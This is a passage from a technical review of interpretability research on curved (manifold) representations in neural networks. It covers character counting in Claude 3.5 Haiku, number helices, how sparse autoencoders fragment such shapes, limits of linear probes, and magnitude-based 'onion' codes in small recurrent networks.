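Each of these heads writes almost along a single direction, and the curve appears only when their outputs add up. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a continuous curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The curve is one-dimensional because the count alone fixes a position on it, but it bends through six dimensions.

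### Why the curve bends

A straight line could separate neighbouring counts as well as a curve does, but it would have to extend much farther from the centre. Suppose all 150 points must lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. The gap between neighbours is then at most 0.013 on a straight line through the centre, and 0.042 around a circle. A curve in six dimensions can go once around one circle while it goes twice around a second and three times around a third. If it is scaled so that every point is at distance 1, the gap is 0.090, nearly seven times the gap on the line. The limit on distance is realistic because transformers rescale activations to a similar length before each layer uses them, which removes much of the difference between short and long vectors.

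A drawback of bending the curve is that distant counts can come to resemble each other. On the six-dimensional curve just described, the cosine similarity between two points falls from 1 to −0.44 when they are a fifth of the way around from each other, then rises to about zero at a third. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar fall and rebound in Haiku and called it ringing. They showed that it occurs when points that resemble only their near neighbours are squeezed into a few dimensions as faithfully as possible.

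A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. An attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If the model stored the current count i and the line width k as lengths along one line, the dot product would be i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are close. If they are instead at angles iα and kα on a circle, the dot product is cos((i − k)α), which is largest when they are equal. Rotating the counts by 5α changes it to

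cos((i + 5 − k)α),

which is largest five characters before the limit. A rotation is a linear operation, so a head can carry it out with its ordinary weights.

### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of each line at the line-break token, on a curve similar to the one for the current character count. In the residual stream, Gurnee and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 between the probe directions for counts and those for widths. Transforming both sets with the weights of one attention head raised the similarity to almost 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call the first head's transformation twisting, and it makes that head attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

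One such head gives only a rough estimate of the distance, since its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. The sum of their outputs traces a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

The final decision about whether to break the line can be made linearly. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate bending. The line should break if the next token is longer than the remaining space, and a flat boundary separates the cases where it is from those where it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

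### Interventions and illusions

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues set the count's subspace to zero in one early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another number. Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also worked.

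These experiments show that later layers read the count from this subspace. They don't test whether the curvature matters, because every inserted value was a point on the curve. The evidence that curvature matters comes from the twisting heads, whose weights line up the two curves at an offset.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to predict how to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which a new count may need to start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers called this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which added arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

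They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most strings lowered it moderately and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction substantially. Most of these also occur in code or as separators, and the strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The "@@" marker also misled Haiku when it was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

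### What linear methods found

A linear probe for the count has an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. This is possible because a winding curve can still advance steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does, and the probe measures position along that direction. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would mean a typical error of about five characters, which is more than the two characters by which "aluminum" overflows its line. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of five. The representation becomes sharper in later layers.

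Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with one-dimensional linear probes and interventions, but made little progress. They hadn't yet separated the current count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. These mistakes would have hampered a nonlinear probe too.

Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, that had 10 million features. Ten of these respond to the character count, each over its own range. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, a feature that covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another that covers 45 to 65 are both active. Because the ranges overlap, about two features are active at most counts. The ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers compare the features to place cells, mammalian neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular part of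 its surroundings.

The dictionary therefore split the character count among several features, each covering part of its range. When the researchers first read texts that activated these features, dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences became clear only on text with controlled line widths. The overlapping ranges then suggested a curve. Weighted sums of the ten feature directions closely reproduce the average activations for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each direction. The researchers displayed the curve with a projection onto principal components, which is also a linear method.

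### Reproductions in open models

Researchers have since found similar curves in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one was due, how accurately a linear probe read the character count at the best layer, and the share of variance among the average activations that three principal components captured.

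| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² (layer) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 0.363 (6) | 78.8% |

The stronger models also had smooth, ordered curves, and SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B contained features that peak at particular counts. But the probe's R² was a poor predictor of how well a model did the task. The two Pythia models had almost the same R², although one predicted nearly twice as many breaks as the other. Gemma-3-4B had an R² of only 0.491, yet every Gemma-3 model tested predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks.

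Unlike in Haiku, three dimensions are usually enough instead of six, and the count is never easiest to read in the first two layers. T-Tech used a single line width while Gurnee and colleagues used 28, which may explain part of the difference in dimensions. T-Tech also reports that the curves in the stronger models make one turn about every 155 characters. Since the text was wrapped at 150, this may reflect the range of counts in the data rather than a fixed period in the models.

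In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Unlike T-Tech, they also ran interventions. Removing those components sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They also tested whether a cleaner helix would make the model better at the task. The original model misplaced line breaks by an average of 13.5 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced this error to 4.6. Training the model only to move its layer-5 activations onto an ideal helix, with no feedback on its output, reduced it to 7.3. However, copying the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9, so both kinds of training must have improved something outside the helix as well.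 The ideal shape accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the geometry, so the most accurate model did not have the cleanest helix.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest match to the twisting step. It identifies three attention heads in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 70B that track how much of a target length remains when the model writes a sentence of a set word count. In prompts with random strings of equal length, the keys of these heads encode the target length on one curve and the queries encode the current position on another. For two of the heads, the curves line up where the position equals the target, and the similarities show ringing. The third head responds earlier. The same heads are active near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.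 Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it covers a different model and different tasks.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer trained from scratch and found that such a curve emerged at the same point in training as accurate line breaking. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

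### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They used four tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the size of a number, measured in digits. They averaged the activations for each value, then counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages.

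Bracket depth and table column needed one component in the middle and later layers of all three models. Indentation mostly needed two or three, and table row needed between one and four, depending on the model. Number size needed four or five and showed no clear order, although a linear probe could partly predict it (R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new data). Bassi and Tomar conclude that one-dimensional curves form when a model can work out the quantity from the current token alone, and that quantities that require more context or an understanding of meaning produce more complicated or incoherent shapes.

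The evidence for that rule is thin. If one component captures over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, unlike Haiku's curve through six dimensions. The bracket result also depends mostly on depth 0, whose average stands apart from the almost identical averages for depths 2 to 10. The bracket probe scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53 to 57% on new data. The same bracket can occur at any depth, so the token alone doesn't determine the answer. The evidence is stronger for table columns, where the probes reached 98% or more on new data. Gurnee and colleagues had found curves with ringing for both rows and columns in Haiku.

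Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three leading components with those from a token with a different value. This greatly reduced the accuracy of the probes, while replacing random directions almost never did. They didn't test whether replacing the leading components changed the models' output.

### Numbers on a helix

The missing order for number size may say more about the question than about the models. Grouping numbers by how many digits they have puts 10 and 99 together, and would blur any structure within the group. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such structure for the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

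a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first function is a straight line and the others are circles, so together they form a generalised helix. Earlier researchers described numbers in language models as lying on either a line or a circle in base 10, and the helix contains both.

To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a fit with nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about a number.

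Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating one helix by the angle of the other, as if turning a clock hand. In GPT-J, they traced the components that move the two helices to the last token and build the helix for the sum. For the other two models, the main evidence is that the activation before the answer fits a helix for a + b. Other methods of adding could also produce this helix.

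Periodic number codes are common across language models, but *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with the same periodic pattern can differ widely in how well a probe recovers a number's remainder after division.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to the same three models. They read activations at the equals sign in two-digit addition and multiplication problems. Wherever the data clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, which combines two circles. These results refine the original helix finding rather than contradict it.

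Kumar and colleagues then removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for each shape grew. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, so they classed the shape as inherited from those concepts. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, which also required that a probe could read the concept and that changing the shape affected the output. Some failures were inevitable. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so removing the directions for that product should also remove the digit's shape. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others, so a model may well use a shape that a researcher has attributed to the wrong concept.

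## What sparse autoencoders do to a curved representation

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a learned dictionary split the character count among ten features that each covered part of its range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) studied when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits up a curved representation like this one and when it keeps it together. They derived conditions mathematically, trained SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every shape, and then examined SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

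### What it means to capture a shape

The model of Bhalla and colleagues, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, replaces the scaled directions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) with shapes. An activation is then a sum of a few points, one from each shape that is present:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m₁ is a position on the first shape, such as Tuesday on the weekday circle, and f₁ maps that position to a vector in activation space. If every shape is a ray from the origin, each term is a multiple of a fixed direction, so the model reduces to the LRH. Bhalla et al. chose this model because they could prove things about it, and they don't claim that real networks follow it.

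A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations by adding up fixed directions, so its reconstruction of a curved shape depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the shape. For a circle, that dimension is two, although the curve itself is one-dimensional.

By their definition, an SAE captures a shape if a single group of its features can reconstruct every point on the shape to within a small error. The group can have no more features than the number of dimensions the shape spans. For the weekday circle, this would mean two features whose activations serve as coordinates in the plane for all seven days.

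Their theorem gives conditions for an SAE to capture a shape that lies in k dimensions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly those dimensions, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. If the SAE also reconstructs the shape with an error of at most λ, the k features alone reconstruct it with an error of the same order.

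The theorem leaves out much of what could go wrong in a trained SAE. It assumes that training has put the right directions in the dictionary. It replaces the SAE's encoder, which computes all the activations in a single step, with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time. That procedure can use negative coefficients, which an ordinary SAE can't. Two directions with non-negative coefficients reach only the wedge between them, so they can't cover a circle around the origin. A constant offset could move the circle into the wedge, but then both features would have to be active even in texts that mention no weekday. Three directions 120 degrees apart would cover the circle, with two active at a time.

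### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can reconstruct a circle accurately even if no single feature represents the whole circle. If twelve feature directions are spaced evenly around the circle and only the nearest one is active, each feature covers a 30-degree arc, and together they explain 97.7% of the variance. With 24 directions, the unexplained share falls from 2.3% to 0.6%, so training can keep reducing the error by assigning more features to the same circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study this with a model of how training allocates a limited number of features.

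Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for cases where each feature covers part of a shape and only the features' joint activity gives the position on it. If the features hardly overlap, as in the example with twelve directions, the SAE has shattered the shape. In dilution, several features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the shape. The SAE then uses many more features than the shape has dimensions, and no small group of them can reconstruct the whole shape.

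To see when each outcome occurs, they built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 to the same typical size so that large shapes wouldn't dominate the training, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million points and varied how many features could be active at once, from 3 to 25.

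They knew what each shape had contributed to every test point, so they could directly measure how well the SAE captured it. For each shape, they chose the few SAE features whose directions best explained its contribution, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the contribution the SAE still rebuilt.

The score peaked at about four active features. With fewer, each feature served several unrelated shapes, and each shape was split across largely unrelated features. With many more, redundant features were active at every point and the shapes were diluted.

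At the peak of four active features, the SAE had too few to capture every shape. The eight kinds of shape lie in 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once would take about ten active features, and an SAE limited to four has only about one for each. When Bhalla et al. instead measured how cleanly the features separated into one group per shape, the best results came at 8 to 16 active features. An intermediate optimum seems real, but its position depends on the measure. It would be hard to find in a language model, where nobody knows how many concepts are present at a given token. The artificial data were also less crowded, since their 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, while language models probably store far more concepts than they have dimensions.

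Some sparse methods store typical points instead of directions, and describe each activation as a weighted average of these points. This approach suits a single curved shape, but Bhalla et al. prove that it can't separate shapes added together. If a text mentions a day and a city, each stored point stands for a combination such as Tuesday in Paris, and none lies near the weekday circle.

### Temperatures, years and days in Llama

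For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They collected activations for concepts they could vary within a fixed sentence, including temperatures, ages, years, days of the week and colours, and repeated the capture measurement, adding features one at a time. Averaged over concepts and designs, the score levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the concept needed, so the SAEs had diluted the shapes.

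Most of the SAEs represented each year with some features for its last digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about its decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example for temperature, in which a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other.

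Both labels are accurate, but someone reading the dictionary one feature at a time would list cold weather and extreme heat as separate topics and have no reason to suspect that the model arranges temperatures along one curve. A search for a single temperature feature could find nothing. The reconstruction score does not measure this splitting, because it is computed from all the active features together and is equally high whether two features or forty represent the curve.

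It is less clear that the SAEs failed on weekdays. Their features were selective for individual days, and Gupta and colleagues found that the space between the days is mostly empty in the same model. If the weekdays are seven features that share a plane, one SAE feature per day is the right description, even though it lowers the SAE's score on the capture measurement. Temperature and age are more plausible as continuous quantities. When Bhalla et al. steered between the average activations for neighbouring values, the model's outputs changed smoothly. This is some evidence that the intermediate positions are meaningful, but in the weekday experiments the smoothness of the outputs depended heavily on how late in the model the steering was done.

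### Grouping features by when they are active

To recover a shape from its pieces, a researcher must work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features that had similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can fail in every regime, because features that capture a plane may be perpendicular to each other, and features at opposite ends of a tiled curve may point in unrelated directions. They instead group features by their patterns of activity.

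Counting how often two features are active together isn't enough. A feature that is active nearly everywhere coincides with all the others, and two features may coincide only because both accompany a third. The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, separates these effects. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

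p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent once the state of every other feature is known.

The sign of J reflects what the SAE has done to the shape. Features that capture a shape are active together, so their links are positive. Features that shatter it each cover a different tile, so they exclude one another and their links are negative. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links. Bhalla et al. therefore ignore the sign and use a standard community-detection algorithm to find groups of strongly linked features. They keep a group only if a few principal components explain most of the variance in its activations.

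On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, and decoding each group separately recovered the shape's form. For Llama, Bhalla et al. took the three leading features for each of colours, days and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising links separated the three concepts cleanly, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, but similarity of direction did not. With only nine features, the test is small, and it supports using joint activity more than it supports the Ising model in particular. Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle in GPT-2 using similarity of direction, so that measure can work when neighbouring features point in similar directions.

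Bhalla et al. then ran the whole procedure on one SAE without specifying any concepts. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups, along with an unexpected group that tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The steering experiments covered only concepts chosen in advance, so it is unknown whether Llama uses this representation.

Regrouping is limited because dilution, which the SAEs for Llama showed, doesn't produce well-defined groups of features, whereas capture and shattering do. Many of these SAEs' features also respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. Bhalla et al. describe regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution".

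### Scattered or missing?

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless defend SAEs. They argue that an SAE must have preserved the geometry of activations if it reconstructs them well, so the problem lies in how its features are organised and interpreted. In their view, this explains several known complaints about SAEs. Two training runs can produce different dictionaries because many sets of features can cover the same curve. Steering with a single feature works badly because it pushes activations off the curve. Automatically generated labels are misleading because each describes only part of the curve.

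They have some evidence for the point about training runs. Individual features from different SAEs matched poorly, but the points of a given shape were arranged in much the same way across SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar when they trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random initializations. Some features almost never reappeared in another run, yet the unstable features of each run spanned much the same subspace.

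That subspace is much too large to be one curved concept, though. Its effective size was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, or hundreds of dimensions. The unstable features were also mostly rare and tied to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Most of them are therefore unlikely to be pieces of an important concept.

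Straight directions can make dictionaries unstable too. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, and a single direction can then account for almost all of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that SAEs reconstruct this direction from a different combination of features in each run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An unstable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the underlying representation is curved.

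Massive activations also weaken the defence's premise that a good reconstruction score means the geometry is intact. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A structure the size of the weekday circle could disappear from such a reconstruction without noticeably lowering the score. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the most important features recurred far more often. The missed variance fell by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

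This problem probably doesn't affect the SAEs that Bhalla et al. trained. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction in Llama 3.1 8B holds 97% of the variance, nearly all of it because of the first token. If that direction had dominated the training data of Bhalla et al., their SAEs could have scored 97% by reproducing it alone, but most scored between 84% and 89%. The argument from good reconstruction doesn't apply to the variance these SAEs fail to reconstruct, though, and some structure may be missing there rather than scattered.

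Curvature alone also can't explain why steering with SAE features works poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark on controlling which language a model answers in. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3, even though both push activations in a straight line. The two methods also acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

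### When concepts outnumber dimensions

Linear methods can miss a concept even if its representation has no curvature. Garg et al. describe this as a gap between linear representation and linear accessibility. The gap arises because a probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to the probe's weights. If k concepts are active and the total error must stay below ε, each of these overlaps must be below roughly ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow roughly in proportion to k². With the best nonlinear decoders, d only has to grow roughly in proportion to k. Garg et al. prove that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't remove the k² requirement.

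*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) estimates that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical transformer has about 4,000. These two estimates are rough because they set unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery took about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives. Here that would be about 1,840, still well within a typical transformer's 4,000.

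Their smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two active at a time. In a version that can be worked by hand, the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and each active concept has a strength z between 0 and 1. The training data contain concept 1 together with 2, and concept 2 together with 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe has to determine whether z₁ is above 0.5.

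The weights (1, 0.58) give 1 for the first direction, 0 for the second and −1 for the third, so the probe's score is z₁ − z₃. This works perfectly on the training data, where the score is z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 are active and is never positive when 2 and 3 are active. But the probe can fail when concepts 1 and 3 are active together. If z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the probe wrongly outputs no. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three-quarters of the cases for this pair in which the right answer is yes. The activation still determines the answer, because a point between directions 1 and 3 can come only from that pair. A decoder that searches for the few concepts that could have produced the activation gets it right.

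Barin-Pacela et al. ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 simulated concepts. In training, the concepts that appeared alongside concept 1 came from one half of the list, and in testing they came from the other half. They used an iterative solver that searches for a sparse explanation of each activation separately. Given the true directions, the solver was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of concepts, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

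The difficulty was learning the directions from data. With up to 500 concepts, the solver reached 92% using directions it had learned, against 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned directions were poor and the solver fell behind the probe. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the solver while keeping its dictionary didn't help much, which suggests that the dictionary is the main problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder instead in their conference proceedings abstract, but the experiments in the full text don't support that.

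The theorem about capture assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions. In these simulations, training failed to find them once there were enough concepts, even though each concept was a single straight direction, which should be the easiest case for an SAE. So if an SAE has no feature for a concept, that doesn't show that the model lacks the concept or stores it along a curve.

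There is less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the solver averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. On these tasks, interference from other concepts evidently lowered the linear probe's scores very little. But the training and test texts came from the same distribution, and no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so nobody has shown that the failure in the simulations occurs in a real model.

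### The standing of SAEs in late 2026

Researchers now treat SAEs more as a source of hypotheses than as a list of what a model represents, partly because a plausible feature label is weak evidence. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), earlier work found that dictionaries of random features could match trained SAEs on automatic labelling, probing and editing a model's behaviour.

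Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions that older work often treated as one: whether an SAE recovers the intended structure, whether its features have a clear meaning, whether the model uses them in its computation, and whether they are useful for some task. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. They also warn against interpreting an inactive feature as missing information. One reason is absorption, in which a specialised feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a "dog" feature may stay inactive on a text about beagles because the "beagle" feature already carries that information. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful for decomposing activations, as long as researchers keep their limits in mind.

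The same group has since changed the method to search for subspaces. A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks and limits how many blocks, rather than how many single directions, can be active at once, so a whole circle can fit in one block. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that this describes a vision model's activations more compactly than methods based on single directions. An accompanying post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, reports that the method recovered artificial shapes that a standard SAE had fragmented. It adds that allowing negative coefficients helped. An ordinary SAE forbids them, which prevents it from covering a circle with two directions.

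In the vision model DINOv3, the average concept used two to four of the 16 dimensions available in its block. One block covered the parts of an arch, with positions running smoothly from base to top. The method was built to find subspaces and may be biased toward finding them, but the blocks rarely used more than four dimensions when they could have used all 16. Fel et al. tested the method on image models, so it isn't known whether concepts in language models are also usually multidimensional.

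## Sequences stored by magnitude in small recurrent networks

In the weekday and character-count cases, a linear probe recovered at least part of what the model stored, but a small recurrent network can store a sequence in a form that neither linear probes nor ordinary nonlinear ones can decode. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks that store a symbol along the same directions regardless of its position and encode the position by magnitude. They called this an onion representation because reading the sequence means peeling off one layer at a time. They proposed it after two linear hypotheses had failed for the smallest networks.

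### The repeat task

A recurrent network updates a single vector, its state, after each item it reads. It can't look back at earlier items as a transformer does, so the state has to hold everything the network will need later.

Csordás and colleagues gave their networks between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, followed by a marker to start repeating. The network then had to output the same tokens in the same order, receiving each of its outputs as its next input, as a language model does when it generates text. The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, where a unit is one coordinate of the state. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones almost all.

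The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

Here h is the state, u is new content computed from the current token and the previous state, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The update gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A value near 1 replaces the coordinate with new content, and a value near 0 leaves it unchanged.

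### Two searches for subspaces

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, so that some directions hold the first token, others the second, and so on. To look for these subspaces, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. They tested the result by swapping coordinates between two states. For example, if the network reads "k d m c" and, separately, "b q a t", copying the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first should make the network repeat "b d a c". They adjusted the rotation and the assignment to make such swaps succeed, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

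The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own outputs as input, because after producing "d" it could find the stored pair that begins with "d" and output the second token. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each kind of intervention, with the onion hypothesis in the last row.

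| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Token-pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks of the two largest sizes have a subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The 256-unit networks have subspaces for pairs. In the 48- and 64-unit networks, both searches found essentially no such subspaces, although these networks repeat nearly every sequence correctly.

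A failed search might only mean that the method doesn't work on small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received a blank token at each step of the repeat phase instead of their own last output. With 64 units, these networks solved the task perfectly, and the same search found pair subspaces that worked in 95% of cases, so the method can succeed at that size. The check doesn't show the same for 48 units, where the networks without feedback were worse at the task and the pair search worked in only 18% of cases.

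### Gates that close slowly

The third hypothesis came from plotting the update gates. In a 1,024-unit network, different groups of gates close abruptly at different positions. Each group then keeps the content it held when it closed, which gives every position its own coordinates. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces a scale for each position. Suppose the new content depends only on the current token, and the gates are 0.5 for the first token, 0.05 for the second and 0.005 for the third. The final state then contains the first token at a scale of 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.47, the second at 0.05 and the third at 0.005. If the gates had stayed at 0.5, the scales would have been 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with the newest token strongest. Closing the gates makes the first token strongest, which is necessary when the network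 starts to repeat the sequence.

To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token at position j by adding a vector to the state:

sⱼ ⊙ (new token − old token), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

The researchers learned a vector for each token, along with g, γ, β and b, which have one entry per coordinate. The term γʲ lets the scale shrink exponentially with position. Intervening with these learned values succeeded in 87% of cases at 64 units. As a control, they fixed γ and β at 1, so the scale could only grow by the same amount at every position. Accuracy fell to 21%, so learning token vectors isn't enough without the right scales.

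The onion intervention also reaches 94% at 1,024 units, where each position has its own subspace, so its success does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because coordinates with different rates of decay can together imitate gates that close at different times. The evidence for an onion representation in the small networks is that the intervention works where the subspace searches fail. In the 64-unit networks without feedback, by contrast, pair subspaces reach 95% and the onion intervention reaches 41%.

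Csordás and colleagues explain the onion by the network having too few dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can hold in separate directions, while an onion needs only 30 directions. But the 64-unit networks without feedback had the same limit and learned a linear code that was slightly better at the task, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Feedback also matters, because it gives the network a simple way to read the onion.

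### Three tokens at three scales

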